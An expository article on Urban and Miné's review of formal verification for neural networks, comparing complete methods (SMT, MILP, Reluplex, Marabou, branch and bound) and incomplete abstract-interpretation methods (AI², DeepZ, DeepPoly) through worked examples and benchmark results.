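# Urban and Miné's review of neural network verification: complete and incomplete methods

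## What the review asks of a verifier and how it sorts the methods

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained network behaves. Testing checks a finite number of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in a given set. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier, and by 2021 researchers had built dozens of them on different mathematical foundations. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) mainly divides their methods into complete ones, which can settle every question of the right kind but are slow, and incomplete ones, which can handle larger networks but sometimes fail to prove true statements.

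Caterina Urban works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris; Antoine Miné works at Sorbonne Université. Both specialise in abstract interpretation, a theory from the late 1970s about computing with simple shapes, such as intervals, that contain every value a program could produce. Both also have a stake in the field they review. Several of the incomplete verifiers they cover use a technique of Miné's to guard against rounding errors, and Urban is the first author of Libra, a fairness verifier they also review. Airbus and the European Research Council funded part of the work, and the standard by which Urban and Miné judge neural network verifiers comes from aircraft software.

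### The standard from avionics

Aircraft software has to satisfy an international standard, DO-178, before the authorities will certify it. Manufacturers traditionally met the standard with huge test campaigns and manual reviews, which Urban and Miné say cost more than half as much as developing the software. Under the revised standard, DO-178C, manufacturers can also submit mathematical proofs as certification evidence, using the supplement DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who came from Airbus, NASA, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and an engine controls company, described drafting such guidance as an effort to make formal methods a recognised approach. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, people expected to need more guidance than the supplement gave, and in 2012 the agency commissioned worked examples from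 Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

According to the passage quoted in AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, the standard accepts a method as formal analysis only if it is sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". AbsInt sells Astrée, the tool that Urban and Miné treat as the model of success. Astrée reads the C source code of a control program and tries to prove that no execution can cause a run-time error, such as an arithmetic overflow or an access outside an array. It combines more than 40 abstract domains (families of shapes) and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

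Urban and Miné conclude from a 2018 account of the tools used on avionics software that a verification method for safety-critical software should be sound, including for floating-point arithmetic, and automatic. The standard requires soundness, but they infer the need for automation from the tools engineers chose. The same account describes a tool, Frama-C, that proves 95% of its obligations automatically and needs human help with the rest, so industry evidently tolerates some manual work. Neither the standard nor the engineers' choices call for completeness. Astrée is incomplete, and engineers use it because it raises so few false alarms.

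### The question, and what counts as a good answer

The networks in most of this literature are feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer first computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds constants (z = Wx + b, where training has fixed W and b), then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each result, which lets positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually computes only the weighted sums. The whole network is therefore a function f from inputs to outputs, and the verification question is:

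For every x in X, is f(x) in C?

Here X is a set of allowed inputs and C is a set of acceptable outputs. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, gives an example from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. X contains the situations in which an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and C contains the outputs that advise a strong right turn. Local robustness has the same form, where X contains all inputs within a fixed distance of a given image and C contains the outputs that give the image its original label.

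A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved holds. It is *complete* if it can prove every property that holds, given enough time. A failure to prove a true property is a *false alarm*, or "false positive" in some of the literature. If a property is false, some allowed input violates it, and that input is a *counterexample*. Neither soundness nor completeness alone makes a verifier useful, because a program that always answers "not proved" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete.

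Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Urban and Miné conclude that a sound tool for verifying ordinary software must give up full automation, generality or completeness; Astrée, for example, gives up completeness.

A ReLU network, though, is a very restricted program with no loops. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), so a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, and once the pattern is fixed, the rest of the computation is linear. If X and C are described by linear inequalities, a verifier can go through the patterns and use linear programming to check whether each contains a counterexample. With exact arithmetic, this always ends with the right answer. Complete verifiers are therefore possible despite Rice's theorem because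 they handle only restricted programs like these. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that if a network's output is fed back in as its next input, with no limit on the number of rounds, even estimating the worst-case output becomes undecidable.

### Decidable, but hard

Checking all 2ⁿ patterns is infeasible for a network with hundreds of ReLUs, and there are strong reasons to think that no method is fast on every network. Urban and Miné state that the problem is NP-complete, citing the 2017 paper in which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. The problem here is deciding whether a counterexample exists, meaning an x in X with f(x) outside C. The original question, whether f(x) is in C for every x in X, is the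 complement of that problem and is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* states this explicitly and adds that complete verifiers such as Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, certify the coNP-complete version. In practice, anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but nobody knows of a comparably short way to check a proof that none exists.

The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem lies in NP, Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess a bad input, run the network on it and check the output. But the inputs are real numbers, and they had not ruled out that every bad input needs an enormous number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive, which leaves a linear program solvable in polynomial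 time. By a standard theorem, a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of moderate length, which also supplies the missing bound on the bad input. The same argument works for any activation function made of linear pieces.

The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula. It does this by building a network that imitates the formula, with numbers near 0 and 1 standing for false and true. In the original construction, some real-valued inputs could pass the test without corresponding to any satisfying assignment. Katz and colleagues corrected this in a follow-up paper, and Sälzer and Lange give an alternative correction. The first version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, appeared in August 2021, four months after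 the review, so Urban and Miné were relying on a result that still holds but whose published proof was then incomplete.

Later work has shown that most of the cases people hoped would be easy are hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is already coNP-hard to decide whether the single output of a network with one hidden layer stays below a threshold. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) finds coNP-completeness even in networks with one input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four neurons wide. Several versions of robustness verification are also coNP-complete, according to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024). But Sälzer and Lange note that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

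Unless P = NP, a verifier that runs in polynomial time on every network must be incomplete. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how long complete verifiers take on the networks people actually train.

### The two families

Urban and Miné divide the complete methods into three groups. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) is the problem of deciding whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be true. SMT methods express the network and the negation of the property as constraints and look for a solution. A solution is a counterexample; if there is none, the property holds. MILP (mixed integer linear programming) methods give each ReLU a variable that is 0 if the ReLU is inactive and 1 if it is active, then compute the worst output the constraints allow. The third group contains global optimisation methods and methods that refine an approximate analysis until it gives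 a definite answer. Urban and Miné place branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards each case that a computed bound settles, under MILP rather than in its own group. Their example is BaB, a 2018 verification framework by Bunel and colleagues, though they report that it also covers Reluplex, which they place under SMT.

The main group of incomplete methods uses abstract interpretation. The verifier starts from a shape that contains all of X and pushes it through the network layer by layer, enlarging it wherever the exact result would be too complicated to represent. The final shape contains every possible output. If it lies inside C, the property is proved. If part of it lies outside C, the verifier raises an alarm, but the property may be false or the shape may just be too loose. A second group contains the remaining incomplete methods, which use simulation, duality,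 semidefinite programming or linear approximation.

The review attaches a verdict to each family:

| | Complete methods | Incomplete methods |
|---|---|---|
| Typical running time | several hours for hundreds or thousands of neurons | at most a few minutes for thousands of neurons |
| If the property is true | a proof, eventually | a proof or a false alarm |
| Sound for real-number arithmetic | yes | yes |
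| Sound for floating-point arithmetic | typically not guaranteed | often |
| Kinds of network | often only piecewise linear ones | fewer restrictions; some methods handle recurrent networks |

The running times are rough because they summarise experiments that different teams ran on different networks and properties. They support little more than a difference in order of magnitude. Urban evidently still found the summary useful three years later, since *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024), a lecture for master's students, presents the same verdicts in a table of advantages and disadvantages.

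The fourth row stands out when the methods are measured against avionics standards. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so a proof about exact real numbers applies to a slightly different network from the one that will run. The review's account therefore implies that the methods with the stronger mathematical guarantee usually miss part of the first demand, while the methods that raise false alarms often meet it.

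### A network small enough to solve by hand

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier DeepPoly, explains its method on a network with four ReLUs and two inputs, x1 and x2, that each range over [−1, 1]. The original network has two outputs, but the first, x11, is enough to show how the methods differ. The table lists each step of the computation and its value at three input points.

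| Quantity | Computed as | at (0, 0) | at (1, −1) | at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x5 | max(0, x3) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x6 | max(0, x4) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x9 | max(0, x7) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x10 | max(0, x8) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The exact range of x11 takes a few lines of algebra. Since x5 and x6 are never negative, neither is x7, and so x9 = x7 = x5 + x6. Adding x10 = max(0, x5 − x6) gives

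x11 = 1 + max(x5 + x6, 2·x5).

Inside the maximum, the term 2·x5 is at most 4, because x1 + x2 is at most 2 and so x5 is too. The other term, x5 + x6, equals 2·x1 when both ReLUs are active, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so it never exceeds 2. Therefore x11 is at most 5, which it reaches at the input (1, 1), and at least 1, which it reaches at (0, 0). Because the network is continuous, x11 also takes every value in between, so its exact range is [1, 5].

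Three of the four ReLUs, those that produce x5, x6 and x10, receive a positive input for some points of the square and a negative one for others. Such ReLUs are called *unstable*, and they make the problem hard for a machine. The fourth, which produces x9, is active throughout the square.

With the true range in hand, it is possible to mark any verifier's answers to three questions about all inputs in the square:

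- Is x11 at most 6? Yes, with room to spare.
- Is x11 at most 5.2? Yes, but only just.
- Is x11 at most 4.5? No, and (1, 1) is a counterexample.

A sound verifier must never report the third property as proved, and a complete one must also prove the first two. An incomplete verifier might prove only the first and raise alarms on the other two. Unless it also produced a counterexample, its user could not tell which alarm was false.

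## Complete methods: SMT, MILP and branch and bound

A complete verifier would prove the first two properties of x11 and refute the third with an input such as (1, 1). The main argument for exact methods is that they avoid false alarms, which are hard to investigate in a network. An engineer who gets an alarm from Astrée can read the C code it points to, but a network's weights can't be read that way.

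A counterexample, on the other hand, gives engineers something to act on. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked what one ACAS Xu network does when the vertical separation is large and its previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict, but their verifier found an input for which it did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy, already seen in simulations, between the network and the lookup table it was meant to replace. The team planned to retrain the network.

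Because its answers are exact, a complete verifier can also measure robustness. Repeating the query at different distances gives tighter bounds on the largest distance within which an input keeps its classification. For one input, Katz and colleagues found that this distance was between 0.025 and 0.05. An incomplete verifier can prove that an input is robust up to some distance, but if it fails to prove this for a larger distance, the input may still be robust at that distance.

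### The network as a list of constraints

SMT methods write the search for a counterexample as four kinds of constraint, shown here in general and for the property "x11 is at most 5.2":

| Constraint | General form | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input bounds | l ≤ x₀ ≤ u | −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 |
| Weighted sums | zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ | x3 = x1 + x2, x4 = x1 − x2, and so on |
| ReLUs | xₖ = max(0, zₖ) | x5 = max(0, x3), and so on |
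| Negated property | the output lies outside C | x11 > 5.2 |

If no values satisfy every constraint, the property is proved. Each input determines all the later values in the network, so an allowed input that violated the property would, together with those values, satisfy every constraint.

Everything in the list is linear except the ReLUs. A general-purpose SMT solver treats each ReLU as an either/or choice and may have to try every combination. Urban and Miné credit Pulina and Tacchella with the first formal verification method for neural networks, which was tested on a network with only three hidden neurons. Those neurons used the sigmoid, a smooth activation function, which the method approximated with line segments. Making the approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger.

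### Planet's triangle

Planet, a verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers, avoids many of these choices by first solving an easier problem. It uses interval arithmetic to find bounds l and u on the input z of each ReLU. If the ReLU is unstable, so that l is negative and u positive, Planet replaces the equation y = max(0, z) with three linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities enclose a triangle on the graph of y against z, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, so the inequalities allow all of the network's possible behaviours and some impossible ones. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. If it has one, it may be spurious, so Planet fixes an unstable ReLU as active or inactive, tries again, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

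In the example, x3, x4 and x8 all range over [−2, 2], so the upper side of each triangle is half the ReLU's input plus 1. The fourth ReLU is always active, which makes x9 equal to x5 + x6. Therefore

x11 = x5 + x6 + x10 + 1
≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2
≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4
≤ 5.5.

The second line uses x10 ≤ (x5 − x6)/2 + 1, and the third uses the triangles for x5 and x6. The bound proves "at most 6" but not "at most 5.2". The relaxed problem reaches 5.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, because the triangle for x6 allows x6 to be 1 there, while the network gives 0. The triangle is an incomplete method when used without splitting.

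According to Urban and Miné, Planet scaled considerably better than its predecessors. Its test cases included a digit-recognition network with more than a thousand neurons, but it timed out after four hours on hard properties.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and adjusts those that violate a constraint until all the constraints hold or it proves that they cannot all be satisfied. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and also lets them temporarily violate f = max(0, b).

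Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two ReLUs, where b1 = x, b2 = −x and the output is y = f1 + f2. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero, and each repair breaks something else until the last one:

| Repair | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Constraint still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
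| raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f1 + f2 |
| raise f1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 = max(0, b1) |
| raise b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b1 = x |
| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b2 = −x |
| lower b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Reluplex finds the answer, x = 0.5, without having to decide in advance which ReLUs are active. Because repairs can repeat endlessly, the program counts them, and after five repairs to the same ReLU it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. A case is impossible if some variable is outside its bounds and no other variable can be adjusted to bring it back within them. If every case is impossible, the property holds.

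Reluplex limits the number of cases in two further ways. It repeatedly tightens the bounds on its variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. It also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, the program can undo the last three at once.

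Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three almost instantly, but timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how the solvers perform when they have to prove that no solution exists.

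### Marabou

The same research group's next verifier, Marabou, started as a reimplementation of Reluplex. It adds the ability to divide the input set into smaller regions and check them in parallel. It also computes symbolic bounds, which express the limits on a neuron as linear formulas in the network's inputs. Unlike plain intervals, these bounds keep track of when two neurons depend on the same input. Marabou handles convolutional and pooling layers, which are common in image recognition, whereas Reluplex handled only fully connected ones.

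Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that, since the review, DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the tool's default procedure. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to minimise the total, instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. Marabou also recomputes bounds across the whole network at each new stage of the search, by default using DeepPoly, an incomplete method.

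Marabou 2.0 can also produce a proof when it reports that no counterexample exists. The proof is a tree of all the cases the solver considered. For each final case, it lists multipliers that combine the linear equations into one equation that the variables' bounds rule out. A separate program can check this arithmetic without repeating the search, although the tree can be very large. In the 2024 version, proof production did not yet work with parallel solving.

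### MILP: a switch for each unstable ReLU

MILP methods state the either/or choice directly, with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the constraints are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. With δ = 1, the last inequality forces y to equal z. These two settings reproduce the inactive and active ReLU exactly. Only unstable ReLUs need a switch, so the example needs three. A MILP solver that maximises x11 under these constraints returns 5, which is enough to answer all three questions.

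MILP solvers usually begin by letting each switch δ take any value between 0 and 1. Combining the last two inequalities then gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of Planet's triangle, so the two approaches start from the same relaxation.

The quality of the bounds l and u matters a great deal here. An encoding by Cheng and colleagues uses the larger of −l and u in both places. Urban and Miné call this slightly worse, but the difference can be substantial. Suppose l = −1, u = 9 and z = 0, so the true output is 0. With a fractional switch, the encoding above allows outputs up to 0.9, while Cheng and colleagues' encoding allows up to 4.5.

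Good bounds take time to compute, however. Fischetti and Jo ran a MILP solver twice for every neuron, once for its minimum and once for its maximum, and needed an hour or more for networks with hundreds of neurons. MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, first bounds each ReLU's input with interval arithmetic. It solves two linear programs to look for tighter bounds only if the first bounds don't show that the ReLU is always active or always inactive.

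In the example, the interval bounds for x7 are 0 and 4. The lower bound of 0 means the ReLU is always active, so MIPVerify would not refine the upper bound, even though the true maximum is 2. For x8, it would solve the two linear programs and still get [−2, 2] because the network reaches both ends, so that ReLU needs a switch. Urban and Miné report that MIPVerify worked on networks with thousands of neurons and found the nearest misclassified input 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

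### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues recognised branch and bound as the common pattern in these methods. Their framework, BaB, computes a bound on the output for each case, splits the cases that the bound doesn't settle, and stops when it has found a counterexample or run out of cases. Planet and Reluplex both fit this pattern but differ in how they bound a case and when they split it.

One split is enough to finish the example. The triangle gave a bound of 5.5, too high to prove "at most 5.2", so the verifier splits on the sign of x8:

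- If x8 ≥ 0, then x10 = x8 = x5 − x6. The x6 terms cancel, leaving x11 = 2·x5 + 1, which is at most 5.
- If x8 ≤ 0, then x10 = 0 and x11 = x5 + x6 + 1. The triangles for x5 and x6 bound this by x1 + 3, which is at most 4.

Both bounds are below 5.2, so the property holds. The three unstable ReLUs have eight combinations of states, but the verifier needed only two cases. It also didn't need to tighten the second bound, even though the true maximum in that case is 3.

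For "at most 4.5", the same split proves the property in the second case. The first case reaches its bound of 5 only when x5 = 2, which requires x1 = x2 = 1. Running the network on that input gives x11 = 5, so the input is a real counterexample.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. ReluVal, by Wang and colleagues, pushes symbolic bounds through the network, but at an unstable ReLU it replaces the formula with the range from 0 to u. If the final bound is inconclusive, ReluVal halves the input region along the dimension that most affects the output and analyses each half. Smaller regions contain fewer unstable ReLUs and give smaller errors.

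Urban and Miné write that this process converges in finitely many steps, but that requires a margin between the true maximum and the limit to be proved. In a square region of side h in the corner at (1, 1), x4 can be positive or negative however small h is, so ReluVal's rule replaces x6 with the range from 0 to h, which gives a bound of 5 + h on x11. Halving eventually brings this bound below 5.2, but with this rule alone it never proves the true statement that x11 is at most 5. The split on x8 proves it immediately.

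Neurify, by the same group, addresses both weaknesses. It keeps part of the symbolic formula when a ReLU is unstable, and it splits on the ReLUs whose approximation affects the output most. Urban and Miné report that it verified properties of a self-driving network with more than ten thousand hidden neurons.

### ACAS Xu, then and now

The ACAS Xu networks show how far these methods have come. Urban and Miné mistakenly describe each network as having six hidden layers "with 300 neurons each", or 1,800 in total. Katz and colleagues give a total of 300 ReLUs per network, so the test is one sixth the size the review suggests.

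Reluplex was still slow. Some properties took only minutes per network, but proving the first property took an average of 2.7 hours on each of 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four others. Proving that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left took more than five hours. The sixth property took 180,288 seconds, just over two days, and Reluplex never finished checking the seventh.

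Verifiers quickly became faster after that. In the results Urban and Miné collected, Marabou verified every ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour each, using four cores. The best version of BaB solved as many benchmarks as Reluplex and was about a hundred times faster. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and Neurify 5,000 times faster. When Marabou's developers compared it with ReluVal, ReluVal did better on four cores and Marabou did better on 64. Another complete verifier, nnenum, took less than ten minutes on a laptop for the entire set. Most of these figures come from the developers of the faster tool, but the overall trend is too large for that to explain it.

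By 2026 the benchmark was easy for the best tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 186 network-property pairs, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, usually in only a few seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

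The published results don't include property labels, but the order and outcomes of the last six entries match properties five to ten. If they are those properties, Vibecheck proved the two-day property in 8.4 seconds, and α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample to the property that Reluplex never finished checking. The three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

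The competition also shows how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples, then tries to prove the property with two incomplete bounding methods in turn, without splitting into cases. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. The three leading tools all combine their bounds with branch and bound.

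ACAS Xu is a favourable test for such methods, however, because its networks have only five inputs. Halving each input range once produces 32 regions, while doing the same for a small image with 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴. Marabou 2.0 therefore splits input ranges by default only when a network has ten inputs or fewer, and otherwise splits on the ReLUs.

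## Incomplete methods: abstract interpretation from AI² to ERAN

Splitting makes a verifier exact but can produce too many cases to check. In its basic form, abstract interpretation needs only one pass through the network, without splitting, so its running time depends mainly on the network's size.

In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) describe an image of a handwritten 8 in which a brightening attack could change 84 pixels. With 64-bit pixel values, the attack could produce more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. Their verifier, AI² (Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence), proved in a single pass that a convolutional network classifies all of them as an 8.

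Such methods also suit avionics, because they run automatically and, with Miné's technique, can account for floating-point rounding errors. However, they can raise false alarms, so a verifier that fails to prove a property can only return "unknown".

### AI² and the choice of shape

AI² was the first verifier to apply abstract interpretation to neural networks, and its users can choose between several families of shapes. Gehr and colleagues compare three of them on the input points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). A layer computes y1 = 2·x1 − x2, and the verifier must prove that y1 is at least −2. The property holds for the four points themselves, where y1 is −1, 1, −1 and 2.

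| Shape | What it records | Lowest y1 it allows | Property proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a lower and an upper limit for each variable | −3 | no |
| Zonotope | each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms | −2 | yes |
| Polyhedron | linear inequalities between the variables | −1 | yes |

The intervals are 0 to 2 for x1 and 1 to 3 for x2. They allow x1 = 0 with x2 = 3, which gives −3, although none of the four points has both values.

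The zonotope describes the same variables as x1 = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 and x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3, where each noise term ε ranges from −1 to 1. Because both formulas contain ε1, part of it cancels in the subtraction, leaving y1 = 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, which can't fall below −2. The polyhedron includes the inequality x2 ≤ 2·x1 + 1, which gives the exact minimum of −1.

Zonotopes and polyhedra handle weighted sums exactly, so all their imprecision comes from the starting shape and the ReLUs. At an unstable ReLU, AI² splits the shape in two by whether the ReLU's input is negative. It sets the value to zero in the negative part, then encloses both results in a new shape. It can also keep several zonotopes instead of merging them into one.

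Gehr and colleagues tested these options on ten images at six strengths of brightening, which makes 60 properties. On a digit-recognition network with 1,800 neurons, intervals proved 11 of them and zonotopes 43. Allowing up to 64 zonotopes at a time raised the total only to 45. Polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks, so zonotopes were the practical choice. (Urban and Miné give the size of this network as 18,000 neurons, ten times too many.)

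AI² also handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, taking at most an hour. On the hardest of these, which classified colour photographs, zonotopes had a smaller advantage over intervals.

With a limit of one hour per property, AI² proved 57 of the 60 properties on a network with 1,200 neurons, while Reluplex, a complete method, proved three. On a network with 1,800 neurons, AI² proved 45 and Reluplex none. But Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the properties on the larger network. Those properties must be among the 15 that AI² failed to prove, so at least some of its alarms were real, though AI² alone could not show which.

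Gehr and colleagues also used AI² to compare methods of training networks to resist attacks. For 20 images, they measured the largest distance along a standard attack at which AI² could still prove the classification unchanged. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for the best of three defences. This is strong evidence that the defence helped, though a training method could also score well by making a network easier to analyse.

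### DeepZ: a band around each ReLU

Cutting and merging shapes at every unstable ReLU was slow and lost precision. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced this step with a formula in a verifier called DeepZ. If a ReLU's input x ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, its output becomes

y = λx + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

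Here ε is a new noise term between −1 and 1. On a graph of y against x, the formula describes a slanted band whose upper edge is the upper side of Planet's triangle and whose lower edge is a parallel line through the origin. Singh and colleagues proved that no other zonotope rule that changes only y gives a band with a smaller area. Applying the rule takes time proportional to the number of noise terms.

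In the example network, the inputs are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. Both x3 and x4 range over [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 0.5 for the first two ReLUs:

x5 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3
x6 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4

Adding and subtracting these gives

x7 = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4, with range [−1, 3]
x8 = ε2 + 0.5ε3 − 0.5ε4, with range [−2, 2].

The range for x7 contains an error that even plain intervals avoid. Since x5 and x6 are outputs of ReLUs, their sum can't be negative. But the lower edge of the band dips below zero, so DeepZ's rule treats the third ReLU as unstable and adds an unnecessary noise term, with λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. The last ReLU again has λ = μ = 0.5. The result is

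x11 = 2.625 + 0.75ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.625ε3 + 0.125ε4 + 0.375ε5 + 0.5ε6.

The six coefficients add up to 2.875, so DeepZ's range for x11 is [−0.25, 5.5]. Interval analysis gives [1, 7]. DeepZ's upper bound is much tighter but its lower bound is looser, so a verifier that ran both and kept the tighter bound on each side would get [1, 5.5].

DeepZ was fast enough for much larger networks than this. On a digit-recognition network with 88,500 hidden units, it proved 97% of the robustness properties when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. The test was favourable because Singh and colleagues had trained the network with DiffAI, a defence that also uses abstract interpretation. On a smaller network trained the same way, with 34,688 hidden units, the share proved fell from 97% for changes of up to 0.1 to 79% for 0.2 and 37% for 0.3. Some of that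 drop may reflect real misclassifications, which become more likely as the allowed change grows.

### DeepPoly: one formula below and one above

DeepPoly keeps some of the precision of polyhedra with less computation. For each neuron, it stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the neuron's value, both in terms of earlier neurons. It also stores numerical bounds.

For an unstable ReLU, the upper formula is again the upper side of the triangle. DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. If it kept both, x7 = x5 + x6 would have four lower formulas, and a sum of p such ReLUs could have 2ᵖ.

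DeepPoly uses the lower bound that leaves the smaller area on the graph, which is y ≥ 0 if u is at most −l and y ≥ x otherwise. With l = −1 and u = 3, for instance, y ≥ 0 would leave an area of 6, while y ≥ x leaves an area of 2. For these bounds, the full triangle has an area of 1.5 and DeepZ's band has an area of 3. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and the two are equal when u = −l.

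To find a neuron's numerical limits, DeepPoly uses *back-substitution*: it replaces each neuron in the formula with that neuron's own formula until only the network's inputs remain. For x7, this gives

x7 = x5 + x6
≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1)
= x1 + 2
≤ 3.

Adding the separate upper limits of x5 and x6 would have given 4. The substitution gives a tighter limit because x2 cancels in x3 + x4, leaving 2·x1. Where a neuron has a negative coefficient, DeepPoly substitutes its lower formula to get an upper limit and its upper formula to get a lower limit.

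The lower limit of x7 is 0, so DeepPoly correctly treats the third ReLU as always active. For x11, back-substitution repeats the calculation made earlier with Planet's triangle and ends at x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5. The lower limit is 1, which is exact. The three methods therefore answer the three questions as follows:

| Method | Range of x11 | At most 6? | At most 5.2? | At most 4.5? |
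|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | [1, 5] | true | true | false |
| Intervals | [1, 7] | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| DeepZ | [−0.25, 5.5] | proved | unknown | unknown |
| DeepPoly | [1, 5.5] | proved | unknown | unknown |

Back-substitution also helps when the verifier checks a classification. The network's second output, x12, equals x10, and the network chooses the first class whenever x11 is larger than x12. DeepPoly's separate ranges for the two outputs, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so they don't prove which output is larger. But the difference x11 − x12 simplifies to x9 + 1, which DeepPoly bounds between 1 and 4. The network therefore assigns every input in the square to the first class.

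DeepPoly clearly outperformed DeepZ on fully connected networks. Singh and colleagues report that at a distance of 0.01 it proved 69% of the properties on a digit network with 1,810 hidden units, against 46% for DeepZ, and ran up to four times faster. The gap was wider on a network that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, where DeepPoly proved 94% at a distance of 0.015 and DeepZ proved 1%. DeepPoly can bound the curve above and below with lines of different slopes, while DeepZ's lines must be parallel.

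Large convolutional networks gave a less even picture:

| Hidden units | Distance | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% in 5 s | 97% in 50 s |
| 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% in 7 s | 78% in 61 s |
| 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% in 17 s | 43% in 88 s |
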